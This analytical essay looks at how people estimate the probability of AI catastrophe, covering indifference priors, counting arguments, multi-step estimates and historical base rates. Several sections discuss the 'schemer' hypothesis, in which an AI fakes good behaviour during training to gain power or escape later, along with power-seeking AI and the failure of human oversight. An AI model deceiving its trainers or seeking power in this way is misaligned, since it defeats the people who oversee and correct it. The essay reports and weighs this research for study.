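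The philosopher Michael Huemer makes this into a general rule in *Paradox Lost* (2018). He says that when one quantity explains another, people should apply indifference to the one that explains. This works fairly well for cubes if the machine that makes them sets the edge length. In the AI example, yearly risk seems to explain the century's risk, so the rule apparently favours the 90% figure. But other quantities explain yearly risk, such as how many developers have dangerous systems and how good their safeguards are, and an even spread over those would give yet another figure. Most of the danger may also come in the few years around the first system that nobody can control, in which case a constant yearly risk would not explain the century's risk. Picking the fundamental quantity would require already knowing quite a lot about AI risk.

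John Norton, a philosopher of science, thinks that these repairs share a mistake. In "Ignorance and Indifference" (2008), he denies that a probability can represent complete ignorance. If a book can't be both red and blue, the probability that it is red or blue is the sum of the two probabilities. But someone who knows nothing about the book is just as ignorant about "red or blue" as about "red". Norton therefore gives every statement that might be true or false the same value, which he calls I. "Red or blue" then has the same value as "red", and the contradictions disappear.

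This is a better description of complete ignorance than 50%, but it is of little use for making decisions. Nobody can weight a loss by I or use it as a prior in Bayes' theorem. Probabilities have to come from facts about the matter in question, which is Norton's view of evidence generally. If he is right, someone who knew nothing about AI would have no probability of catastrophe, low or substantial, but everyone in this dispute knows something about AI.

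#### Lists with outcomes missing

Most of these methods also assume that a person can list all the possible outcomes, which she can't do under radical uncertainty. In 1930 the chemist Thomas Midgley inhaled a new refrigerant and blew out a candle with it to show that it was neither poisonous nor flammable. A careful observer might have listed leaks, explosions and commercial failure among the possible results, but would not have listed damage to the ozone layer, which chemists first warned about in 1974.

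She could have added "something else" to her list. But with a hundred listed outcomes, indifference gives "something else" about 1%, even though it might include thousands of outcomes. No one knows what share of the unlisted outcomes of AI would be catastrophes, either. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø propose that a person who discovers a new possibility should keep the odds between the old ones unchanged. This is sensible, but it doesn't determine how much credence she should move to the new one. "Catastrophe or no catastrophe" is a complete list, which may be part of the appeal of the 50% rule, but it is complete because it leaves out how either result would come about.

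### Counting possible AIs

The most developed argument of this type counts the goals that an AI might have. Carlsmith asks whether training could produce a "schemer", an AI that performs well in training in order to gain power later. Suppose developers reward a system for collecting gold coins. An honest system will score well only if it wants gold coins or something very like them. A schemer could want paperclips, staples or happiness for all time, because any of these goals gives it a reason to collect coins now so that it can gain power later. More possible schemers than honest systems therefore score well. On what Carlsmith calls the strict counting argument, this means that training will probably produce a schemer.

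Carlsmith doesn't rely on the strict argument, since training may favour one type of system over another. He compares the problem to guessing whether Bob ate at a Chinese or a Mexican restaurant. There may be ten times as many Chinese restaurants, but Bob may prefer Mexican food. Carlsmith gives more weight to a "hazy" version: there seem to be lots of ways to end up with a schemer, so without some reason to think that training avoids them, the possibility deserves substantial weight. He admits that this reasoning is unprincipled. He put the chance of scheming at about 25% for AIs that pursue goals, are sophisticated enough to scheme and are trained with methods like those of 2023, and said this was a gut estimate.

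Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, answered the counting argument with a parody. Researchers trained a network to add four-digit numbers by giving it 992 examples out of 100 million possible problems. The number of ways to answer those 992 correctly and assign any of the 19,999 possible sums to each remaining problem has more than 430 million digits. Virtually all of these ways are useless on new problems. By the counting argument's logic, the network should have memorised the examples and learned nothing about addition, a failure called overfitting. But such networks do learn to solve new problems, and wider networks, which can represent more of the useless answers, usually do better.

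Bad networks are possible. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately produced some that were almost perfect on their training examples and no better than chance on new ones. Ordinary training avoids them. Belrose and Pope conclude that the principle of indifference itself is the mistake. It works for dice only because people make dice to be fair. Even a fair die could in principle come to rest at any angle, but it practically never stops on a corner. Belrose and Pope put the chance of scheming arising spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

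The parody works against the strict argument, but it doesn't support 0.1%. Someone who rejects a bad argument for scheming should return to whatever she thought before hearing it. Belrose and Pope offer some evidence about training. For example, networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs do, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour sharply when it notices a chance to escape. Their low figure depends on such evidence, which they set out only briefly.

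#### Replies to the parody

Carlsmith answered by extending the example of Bob. Bob's city has a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican and one Indian, and it also has a thousand cinemas, a hundred golf courses and one escape room. Someone guesses from these numbers that Bob ate Chinese food and saw a film, then learns that he played golf. Carlsmith thought this should make her only slightly less confident about the Chinese food, because Bob's taste in leisure is weak evidence about his taste in food. Similarly, training's avoidance of overfitting is evidence against scheming only if schemers share the property that training avoids. He also asked how people who reject indifference would treat a town of a thousand people, one of whom is a murderer. A chance of one in a thousand for a given resident seems about right, even though the murderer wasn't chosen by a fair lottery.

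The murder case is a good defence of equal probabilities in some situations, because the residents are comparable units. Each is one person, and most could have committed the crime. Possible goals aren't comparable units, since "paperclips" could count as one goal or as a million slightly different ones.

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher at Anthropic, gave a more technical reply in the discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay. He argued that they had counted the wrong things. Many settings of a network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, can produce the same behaviour. If a system has 100 binary digits to set, a simple behaviour that fixes 20 of them leaves 2⁸⁰ possible settings, while a complicated one that fixes 60 leaves 2⁴⁰, about a trillionth as many. Counting settings therefore favours simple behaviour, and a network that has learned addition may be simpler than one that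 has memorised 992 answers.

*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) gives this reply some support. Scherlis and Belrose measured how much of the space of possible weights behaves like a given trained network, and found that overfitted networks took up less of it than networks that performed well on new cases. The results fit the hypothesis that training succeeds largely because simple functions occupy more of the space, although Scherlis and Belrose doubt its strongest form, in which training is equivalent to a fair random draw. Counting over weights may therefore give the right answer about overfitting, even though the parody refutes counting over possible answers.

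Counting over weights doesn't necessarily predict scheming. A schemer's goal may be simpler than honesty, but Carlsmith thinks the difference is tiny. If a model with a trillion weights uses 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts such as honesty, each concept takes about a million weights, or a millionth of the total. A schemer has to understand honesty anyway to fake it, and it also has to plan its deception, which may take additional weights.

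#### The exchange of 2025 and 2026

The argument resumed in the comments under Belrose and Pope's essay after *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out in 2025. A reviewer asked why deep learning works at all if most goals compatible with good training scores are bad. AI assistants follow instructions in languages that hardly appear in their instruction training. In one experiment, a game-playing agent trained to fetch a coin learned to run to the right instead, because the coin was always on the right. Moving the coin in a couple of per cent of the training games fixed the problem, even though countless strange rules would also have fitted the new examples.

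Steven Byrnes replied that counting and simplicity amount to the same argument. It takes fewer words to specify a system with some goal than one whose goal is helpfulness, and a goal left unspecified will probably be the wrong one. A capable schemer would also score well in training whatever its goal, so good results could not rule it out. But he agreed that such a schemer is far beyond the coin-fetching agent, and perhaps not a good way to think about current language models either. He conceded that if other evidence showed that such scheming was not a realistic possibility, counting would provide negligible evidence of doom. The count therefore matters only if an AI understands its situation and plans for the long term, which is a question about actual systems.

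Other critics have attacked the form of the argument. Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, compares it with the creationist argument that proteins can't have arisen by chance because almost no possible sequences of amino acids make a working protein. The comparison is useful because training selects among networks, as evolution selects among sequences. But training selects for good scores, and nobody has shown that it also selects for goals people would be happy with.

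*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) begins with a puzzle that the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published in 1889. The puzzle is how likely a random line across a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle that just fits inside the circle. The answer is 1/3 if you pick the line's two ends at random, 1/2 if you pick its distance from the centre at random, and 1/4 if you pick its midpoint at random from anywhere in the circle. The essay argues that "random" means nothing until somebody specifies the procedure, and that the same is true of a "random" superintelligence.

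A commenter called williawa objected that almost any reasonable procedure makes friendly goals rare. Some of the possible weight settings for an enormous network would produce a superintelligence, but only a vanishingly small fraction of those would produce a friendly one. The essay's author called this a counting argument about counting arguments, and gave an example from biology. Hardly any of the possible sets of DNA that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would produce one with legs, yet evolution produced legs repeatedly because they were useful.

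The rarity of friendly settings is also less worrying than it sounds, because the settings of every useful network are rare. Scherlis and Belrose estimate that a random draw would produce something that behaves almost exactly like one small language model about once in 10^360,000,000 tries, yet training produced that model. Even williawa thought that most of the work lay in finding out what training does. In an illustration with made-up numbers, williawa used the count of settings to give a random superintelligence a one in 10⁹⁹⁹⁹ chance of being friendly, then used guesses about training to give one developed from a language model about 20% and one with further training perhaps 50%.

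The essay's author accepted that counting provides some evidence, but less the further it departs from how developers train real systems. When he suggested that people might hold no definite probability at all, williawa replied, as Ramsey and Savage had argued, that bets reveal one. Williawa offered him a billion dollars if superintelligence doesn't kill everyone, against one cent if it does. But accepting this bet only commits a person to a probability of survival above about one in a hundred billion, which both optimists and pessimists in this dispute would grant.

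### What indifference can support

Treating outcomes as equally likely can't support either a low or a substantial estimate without further evidence. Someone who lists a hundred scenarios and gets 1%, and someone who counts possible minds and gets near-certain catastrophe, have both assumed that the things they counted are equally likely. Ordinary knowledge makes that assumption plausible for suspects in a small town, but for AI it would take evidence about how each outcome could come about.

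The principle can still help identify a weak estimate. Someone who has reached a figure by treating outcomes as equally likely can repeat the calculation with another partition that seems just as reasonable. If the answer drops from 90% to 50%, as it did when probability was spread evenly over century-long risk instead of yearly risk, the figure came largely from the choice of partition. If the answer barely changes, they probably have evidence that would have led to a similar figure without the principle.

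## Whether added uncertainty raises or lowers an estimate

Most people in the dispute have reached their estimates through arguments about AI, and many admit that those arguments could be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out what such an admission should do to an estimate. They were writing about asteroids and particle colliders, for which scientists sometimes publish extremely low probabilities of disaster. Suppose a report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion. That is the chance if the report's reasoning is sound, and a reader also has to allow for the possibility that it isn't:

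total risk = (risk if the analysis is sound × chance that it is sound) + (risk if it is flawed × chance that it is flawed).

If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report contains a serious flaw, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster if it does, the total chance of disaster is just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the report's figure of one in a billion, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

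The same formula works for AI, as two examples with invented figures show. A sceptic's argument implies a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, but she thinks there is a 5% chance that the argument is flawed, in which case she would put the risk at 10%. Her total is 0.095% + 0.5%, or about 0.6%. A pessimist's argument implies a 95% risk. He thinks there is a 20% chance that it is flawed, and he would also put the risk at 10% in that case. His total is 76% + 2%, or 78%. Allowing for a flawed argument makes her estimate about six times as high and lowers his by 17 percentage points.

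Doubt about an argument therefore moves an estimate towards the fallback, meaning whatever the risk would be if the argument failed. Someone whose argument and fallback both give 10% stays at 10% however much she doubts the argument. Ord and colleagues agreed with the objection that, in general, extra uncertainty could just as easily lower a risk estimate as raise it. But they were discussing extremely low estimates, and almost any alternative to one in a billion is higher. They added that doubt lowers extremely high estimates for the same reason.

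Doubt has a limited effect on either person's estimate. If the chance of error is 5%, the sceptic's estimate cannot rise above about 5.1%, even if a flaw in her argument would make catastrophe certain, and the pessimist's cannot fall below 76%. If the pessimist's fallback estimate is 10%, he would have to think his argument more likely to be wrong than right to come down to 50%.

The fallback estimate also needs a defence. A flaw in an argument for safety removes a reason to feel safe, but it is not evidence of danger. If the sceptic has other good grounds for 0.1%, her fallback may also be 0.1%, and doubting the argument does not change her estimate. Some people would fall back on 50% because they know nothing else, but that relies on the principle of indifference and on a choice about how to divide up the possibilities.

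### How likely a mistake is

Ord and colleagues looked for mistakes in three places: the background theory, the model that applies the theory to a particular case, and the calculations. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. Hospital staff get the dose wrong about 1 to 2% of the time, even though a mistake can kill. One statistical study estimated that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Journals retract papers only for conspicuous errors, so the true rate of serious flaws is probably higher.

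These rates make some published probabilities look absurdly low. Critics of the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, feared that it might produce a black hole that would destroy the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) records that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. If there was a one-in-a-million chance of a mistake in the physics, and a one-in-a-million chance of disaster given a mistake, the risk was about 10⁻¹². That may be low enough to accept, but it is at least 10²⁸ times Mangano's figure.

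Arguments about AI don't rest on any theory as well tested as particle physics, so assuming only a 5% chance of error is generous to either side. If the chance of error is 50% and the fallback is still 10%, the sceptic's estimate rises from 0.1% to about 5%, and the pessimist's falls from 95% to about 53%. The ratio between them shrinks from 950 to about 10. If both sides shared a fallback and took radical uncertainty as seriously as they often say they do, their estimates would be much closer than they are.

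A sceptic can reduce the effect of doubt by finding a second, independent argument for the same conclusion. If each argument has a 5% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 0.25%. If one sound argument is enough to justify an estimate of 0.1%, her overall estimate falls from 0.6% to about 0.12%. This calculation doesn't hold if the arguments share an assumption. For example, "people would notice in time" and "people would switch it off" may both depend on AI not being much cleverer than the people watching it.

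We can also count the same doubt twice. The superforecasters' 0.38% is presumably their overall view, which already includes some allowance for their own mistakes. If the pessimist above applied his correction ten times, he would go from 95% to about 19% without learning anything. Before adjusting someone's estimate for error, we need to know whether it is based on a single argument or on everything she believes.

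### Dangers that are hard to analyse

Ben Garfinkel observed on the Effective Altruism Forum that people who study threats to human survival worry most about the ones that are hardest to analyse. Climate researchers have models with a fair track record and evidence of how people and other species coped with past changes in temperature. There is less to go on when studying the risk from AI with the wrong goals: loose analogies, abstract arguments built on ambiguous concepts, a single and not very close precedent in the evolution of human intelligence, and present-day systems that may differ greatly from future ones.

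Garfinkel thinks a person who first hears of such a danger might reasonably give about a 10% chance that it will by default end in existential disaster. If she could then see the matter much more clearly, she would have about a 90% chance of becoming less worried. Worry about dangers that are easy to study usually fades because people get that clarity, but they can't get it about AI, so their worry stays. Garfinkel concludes that people might be especially concerned about AI mostly because it is hard to analyse.

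She can be right to hold 10% today even if greater clarity would probably lower her estimate. Under the averaging rule from the first section, her current estimate should equal the average of the estimates she might reach later, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose that clarity would take her to 1% in nine cases out of ten and to 91% in the tenth. Her average is then 0.9% + 9.1%, or 10%. Similarly, a patient with a suspicious scan can expect good news and still want the biopsy. Garfinkel therefore calls the concern coherent, although he admits that people who act on it will probably look a bit misguided afterwards.

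His reasoning counts against lowering an estimate, but it doesn't support the starting figure. Someone who began at 0.1% and learned nothing would still be at 0.1%, and the difficulty of the subject would give her no reason to go higher. Garfinkel recognises this. He thinks some worried people start near 50%, while he and others start low and need to be persuaded to go higher, and that nobody has a clear method for choosing between these priors. If evidence can move people only a little, different priors could explain much of the spread in their estimates.

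### Multiplying steps

Many people estimate the risk by dividing it into steps, and how they arrange the steps can affect the estimate more than anything they know about them. In each row below, every step has a 50% chance and is independent of the others.

| How the steps fit together | Calculation | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe requires all of six steps | 0.5⁶ | 1.6% |
| Humanity has four ways to survive, and any one is enough | 0.5⁴ | 6% |
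| Catastrophe has six routes, and any one is enough | 1 − 0.5⁶ | 98% |

An argument is conjunctive if several things must all happen for its conclusion to hold, and disjunctive if any one of them is enough. Soares, who holds that disaster is the default, treats survival as the conjunctive outcome.

The best-known conjunctive estimate is in Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He considered AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as hacking or scientific research, and that make plans and understand what gaining power would do for them. He asked whether such systems would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He defined an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures realistically open to civilisation, which could include one where people survive but permanently lose control. He gave each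 step towards catastrophe a probability, assuming the earlier steps had happened.

| Step, by 2070 | Chance, given the earlier steps | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
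| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The result of about 5% changes easily. Carlsmith's low and high figures for the steps gave results from about 1% to about 40%, and he said that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. In May 2022, a year after first publishing the report, he raised his overall figure to more than 10%. Small changes to the steps are enough for such a rise. For example, changing the first five to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46% (invented figures) gives 10.4%.

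#### The multiple stage fallacy

Yudkowsky coined the term "multiple stage fallacy" for one way that estimates made by multiplying the probabilities of several steps can come out too low. The error is in the probabilities people choose. Multiplying them is valid, provided each one assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

People estimating a later step may forget to assume that the earlier steps have happened. If a bag contains either only red marbles or only blue ones, with an even chance of each, then every draw has a 50% chance of being red before anyone draws. But the chance of six reds in a row is also 50%, not the 1.6% you get by multiplying six 50% chances, because if the first marble is red, the rest must be too. Carlsmith's fifth step also depends on the earlier ones. It concerns what happens after AI has already done a trillion dollars' worth of damage, in a world where people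 had warnings and failed to prevent it. Someone who estimates its probability with today's fairly orderly world in mind will give too low a figure.

People are also reluctant to call anything 95% likely. If six steps each have a true chance of 90%, the chance of all six is 53%, but an estimator who cautiously says 80% each time gets 26%. With 20 steps, the true figure is 12% and her estimate is just over 1%. And some of the steps may not be necessary. Carlsmith accepts that his total is a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI before 2070, because a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true, and he would add a percentage point or two for this.

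Carlsmith knew about the objection and tried other versions of his argument. One with three steps gave about 5%, and versions listing reasons things would be fine gave about a 95% chance of avoiding the catastrophe. These checks are weak, as he more or less concedes, because he was used to his six premises and tried to make the figures agree. He also points out that using fewer steps can hide how many things have to happen. Some outcomes do depend on a long series of events, so calling an estimate an example of the multiple stage fallacy doesn't refute it. A critic has to say which step's probability is too low, or which step isn't needed.

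*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy* describes the same mistake in the other direction. A person who wants an event to seem likely can list many routes to it and slightly overestimate each. If six independent routes to catastrophe each have a true chance of 2%, the total is about 11%, but someone who gives each route 10% gets 47%. Routes can also depend on the same condition. If all six require the same superhuman AI, and there is a 50% chance that anyone builds it, the total cannot exceed 50%, however many routes she lists. People who say that AI could kill everyone in countless ways are often describing what one such system might do, so most of their routes share that condition.

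### Four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the ways in which humanity might come through. They find four:

- Technical plateau: the science proves too hard, and nobody ever builds an AI powerful enough to destroy humanity.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would lead to one.
- Alignment: such systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity.
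- Oversight: some of them do have destructive goals, but people can reliably detect and disable them.

Cappelen and colleagues compare these four layers to slices of Swiss cheese with holes in them, and humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. If each layer has a 50% chance of working when the earlier ones have failed, the chance of destruction is 6.25%. At 90% for each layer it is 0.01%, and at 10% it is 66%. They count extinction, near-extinction and the loss of the ability to make meaningful choices as destruction, and they consider the next few thousand years. Their figures should therefore be higher than forecasts of extinction by 2100 that rest on the same view of AI.

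They also accidentally give an example of what Ord and colleagues had in mind. In a preprint of the paper, a "hesitant pessimist" gives each layer a 5% to 25% chance of working, from which they calculate a risk of roughly 24% to 81%. The lower figure should be 32% (0.75 to the fourth power). The error doesn't affect their argument, but they made it in a very simple calculation.

Cappelen and colleagues think the risk is at least about 5%, because each layer faces a serious difficulty. Recent progress and heavy investment count against a technical plateau. A ban would need worldwide agreement when every country and company has a reason to defect. Powerful systems may compete with people for resources or resist human attempts to control them, and no safety method is perfectly reliable forever. They argue that even someone who sees an 80% chance of either a technical plateau or a ban must be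 at least 75% confident in alignment or oversight to keep the risk below 5%. They call that a strong attitude, but a 50% chance that alignment succeeds, plus a 50% chance that oversight works if alignment fails, already gives 75%.

Much lower estimates do require confidence. To reach 0.1%, someone who trusts all four layers equally has to give each about an 82% chance of working after the others have failed. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that alignment and oversight are not independent, because an AI in conflict with people would also be harder to monitor, which is a reason to lower the figure for oversight. But a failure of alignment might also cause an accident that frightens governments into a ban.

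Cappelen and colleagues write about survival, but like Carlsmith they treat destruction as conjunctive, because four things have to fail. The multiple-stage objection therefore applies here too. Adding a fifth layer with a 50% chance of working would halve the 6.25%, and they allow that there may be other ways to survive. In a reply to critics, they doubt that people could deter AIs vastly more powerful than themselves, and they stress that alignment could fail at any time over thousands of years. Such a long period raises the estimate, because a layer has to hold throughout it.

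### Which average to use

Uncertainty about the probability of each step can also change the estimate. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Alex Bates asked 42 people from communities interested in the subject for their probabilities on a version of Carlsmith's steps. The questions assumed that somebody would build AGI and concerned an out-of-control system permanently disempowering humanity. Multiplying the average answers gave a risk of 18.7%. Bates then picked one respondent's answer at random for each step, multiplied the answers together, and repeated this 5,000 times. The risk was below 3% in about half of the runs and 50% or more in about one in twenty. The typical risk, measured by the geometric mean, was 1.6%.

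The method comes from earlier work on why we see no aliens. It gives many low results because it multiplies the probabilities of the steps, so one low probability makes the product low. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% give 1.3%, and adding more steps can't raise that figure because even a certain step only multiplies it by one.

A simpler case shows what the averages mean. Suppose that catastrophe requires three independent steps, and that each is equally likely to have a 1% chance or a 99% chance. There are eight equally likely combinations:

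| Steps with a 99% chance | Combinations | Risk in each |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 1 | 97% |
| Two | 3 | 0.98% |
| One | 3 | 0.0099% |
| None | 1 | 0.0001% |

The risk is below 1% in seven of the eight cases, but the ordinary average across all eight is 12.5%, nearly all of it from the single bad case. The geometric mean, found by multiplying the eight risks and taking the eighth root, is about 0.1%.

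The figure to use for the chance of catastrophe, and for betting on it, is 12.5%, which weights the possibilities in the same way as the formula from Ord and colleagues. There is still a seven-in-eight chance that the danger is small. The geometric mean indicates the typical order of magnitude. Forecasters also use it to combine different people's opinions about one event, but here it badly understates the chance of catastrophe.

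Readers of Bates's essay objected that if the risk is equally likely to be 3% or 33%, then it is simply 18%. The ordinary average of Bates's simulations was just under 10%, six times the headline figure of 1.6%. Bates accepted that people could argue about the best average, but maintained that the spread matters more because it affects what to do. In Bates's example, an estate agent says that a house has a 10% chance of catching fire each year. A builder then explains that the chance is 50% if Smith did the wiring and 1% if he didn't. An insurer who cannot find out who did it should still charge for a 10% risk, but the owner should find out, because she ought to rewire or sell the house if it was Smith and can relax if it wasn't. This is a good argument for studying which steps are really difficult, but it doesn't justify replacing 10% with 1.6%.

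The simulated worlds also seem unlikely to correspond to anything like Smith's wiring. One person might say 50% because she thinks survival depends on something as random as a coin toss. Another might say 50% because he thinks control will turn out to be either very easy or nearly impossible. Bates's method treats these answers alike, although only the second person has described a low-risk world and a high-risk one. The claim that we probably live in a low-risk world therefore describes how people's answers vary, and may provide little information about AI.

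Mixing different people's answers also treats the steps as independent, which Bates acknowledges as a serious weakness. Suppose the three steps in the simple case all depend on one fact, such as whether control is easy, so that either all have a 1% chance or all have a 99% chance. The ordinary average then rises from 12.5% to 48.5%, and the risk is low in only half the cases. Bates's model also covers only one AGI. If developers built 20, each with an independent 1.6% chance of causing catastrophe, the total risk would be about 28%.

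## Whether the historical record sets a low default

Every estimate so far has depended on somebody's judgement about AI. Starting from the past seems to avoid this, since humanity has survived every invention to date and most predicted upheavals never happened. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s whatever anyone did. There were deadly famines in that decade, but they killed far fewer people than he predicted. Such cases support the status quo default, the presumption that things will go on much as before unless there is strong evidence to the contrary. Someone who accepts it can admit to knowing very little about AI and still have a very low credence in catastrophe.

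### Why forecasters start from the past

A reference class is a set of past cases similar enough to a new one to be worth counting, and a base rate is how often the outcome occurred in that set. In 2002 American intelligence agencies stated with high confidence that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, but it turned out to have none. In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) calculated base rates that someone who knew nothing about Iraq could have used. Eight of 194 countries, about 4%, had nuclear weapons or were suspected of having them. Including chemical and biological weapons raises the figure to 13%, and counting only the Middle East raises it to 17%. The gap between 17% and near certainty didn't show that Iraq had no weapons, but it was a reason to check the evidence again. Chang and colleagues found no sign that the analysts had made the comparison.

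Over four years of tournaments sponsored by American intelligence agencies, the same researchers gave randomly chosen forecasters less than an hour of training, which included advice to start from plausible reference classes. The trained forecasters' Brier scores were 6 to 11% better than those of untrained forecasters. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, which covers two years of competition, also lists such training as one of three things that improved accuracy. The training covered several skills, so neither result shows how much of the gain came from using base rates.

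More direct evidence comes from comparing people with simple rules. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues' *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* cites the psychologist Philip Tetlock's earlier finding that experts had trouble beating base rates when they predicted changes of leader, policy and economic indicators. The 2022 tournament on existential risk produced a similar result. When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. On those questions, individual forecasters did no better than a rule that nothing would change, or a rule that current trends would continue.

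People also go wrong when they treat ignorance as a reason for a middling probability. titotal imagines asking a friend, Ed, how likely the Yellowstone supervolcano is to have a giant eruption in the next fifty years. Ed knows little about volcanoes and thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure that it won't, so he says 5%. The best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, roughly 700 times lower. An advocate of the status quo default can argue that people who estimate a 5% chance of AI catastrophe out of modesty are making the same mistake.

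This is a strong case on ordinary questions, but the institute explains that the simple rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events, which did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose slow-changing subjects for their long-range study, which used forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about national borders and the spread of nuclear weapons. They could score the last forecasts in 2022. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders, so specialist knowledge can sometimes help even over decades. The study was small, and the forecasters had little time to think.

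Nobody has shown how far skill at forecasting ordinary questions carries over to unusual ones. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions. But in a test about a year earlier, they did much worse on conditional questions, such as how the stock market would do if a particular party won an election.

### Two records and one formula

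Scott Alexander showed that the past can easily support opposite answers. In his reply to Cowen on Astral Codex Ten, one side points to a hundred major inventions since agriculture, none of which killed humanity. The other points to about a dozen occasions when an intelligent species gave rise to a more intelligent one, and says the newcomer wiped out its predecessor every time. Users of the forum LessWrong call this exchange "reference class tennis". Alexander thinks choosing between the classes takes as much argument as the original question.

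Laplace's rule of succession turns each record into a probability. If an outcome occurred s times in n cases, then

chance that it occurs in the next case = (s + 1) / (n + 2).

This is the formula for the untested coin in the first section, so it treats every case as another toss of the same coin. With no extinctions in 100 inventions, the chance that the next invention causes extinction is 1/102, or about 1%. With 12 displacements in 12 successions, the chance that the next succession ends in displacement is 13/14, or about 93%.

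Other ways to count the same past give other answers. The first and third rows below use rough counts added for comparison.

| Past cases | Number of cases | Times the worst happened | Chance for the next case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centuries of human existence | 3,000 | 0 | 0.03% |
| Major inventions since agriculture | 100 | 0 | 1% |
| Inventions that might have killed most people (nuclear weapons, engineered germs) | 2 | 0 | 25% |
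| More intelligent successor species | 12 | 12 | 93% |

The first three rows describe the same history, in which humanity never died out. The estimate rises from 0.03% to 25% only because the number of cases falls. With no cases, the formula gives one half, so a Stone Age farmer using it would have given the first invention an even chance of killing everyone. The 1% therefore depends partly on the principle of indifference and shares its problems. On the same assumptions, the chance that at least one of the next hundred inventions ends humanity is 100/201, or about 50%, which hardly anyone who finds the record reassuring believes.

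Dividing one's trust between Alexander's two classes doesn't produce a low figure either. Someone who puts 95% of her trust in the inventions and 5% in the successor species gets an estimate of about 5.6% (0.93% + 4.64%). To stay below 2%, she can put only about 1% of her trust in the successor species, so a low default requires rejecting that class almost completely.

### Whether smarter species wiped out the others

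There are good reasons to trust this record less than Alexander's summary suggests. No species built its successor the way a company builds an AI. New species arise as populations change over many generations, and sometimes a whole population gradually becomes the later species without dying out. Alexander's examples include the change from *Homo habilis* to *Homo erectus*, but fossils from Kenya suggest that the two lived in the same region for almost half a million years. Nobody knows why most of the early species disappeared, and changes in climate may have mattered as much as more intelligent rivals.

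The Neanderthals are the best-documented case, though they were cousins of modern humans, not ancestors, and had brains about as large as ours. They overlapped with modern humans in Europe for several thousand years and vanished about 40,000 years ago. Competition probably contributed, but the Neanderthal population was always small, and the two groups interbred. Most people whose ancestors lived outside Africa carry around 2% Neanderthal DNA.

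The effect of these corrections depends on how the doubtful cases are treated. Suppose, for illustration, that only three of the twelve were real displacements. If the other nine were successions in which the older species was not displaced, Laplace's rule gives 4/14, or 29%. If they don't belong in the class at all, it gives 4/5, or 80%. The count is much too uncertain to support 93%, but Alexander used the class to show that base rates could not settle the argument, and it still shows that.

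The historical record still contains worrying precedents. Several human species once lived at the same time, and only one remains. Chimpanzees and gorillas have survived alongside humans, who are far more intelligent, but humans have destroyed much of their habitat and will largely decide whether they go extinct. Their situation is a closer precedent for losing control of the future than for extinction.

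### Whether AI belongs among the inventions

The inventions have a cleaner record, but most of them are little like the AI that people fear. A plough doesn't act on its own, make plans, copy itself or change its approach when people try to stop it. Current AI still resembles ordinary inventions in many ways, since companies sell it and users can usually switch it off, but developers are working to make it act for longer with less supervision.

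There are better precedents for creations that act on their own. In 1859 a settler in southern Australia released about two dozen rabbits for hunting, and within decades their descendants had overrun much of the continent. The rulers of medieval Egypt bought and trained slave soldiers, the Mamluks, who overthrew the dynasty in 1250 and held power for more than 250 years. In both cases people lost control of what they had introduced for their own purposes. Neither case came close to wiping out humanity, so examples like these would support a fairly high chance of losing control of AI and a low chance of extinction.

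*On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems*, an essay in From the New World, uses past technology to make a different argument, that AI will stall. It observes that earlier scientific and industrial revolutions began with rapid progress and then ran into diminishing returns, long before producing anything like superintelligence. The essay addresses people who doubt every particular story of AI catastrophe but still give the general idea a 1% or 5% chance. It argues that tiny probabilities are normal in large systems. For example, the chance that 20 tossed coins all land heads is less than one in a million, and for 40 coins less than one in a trillion.

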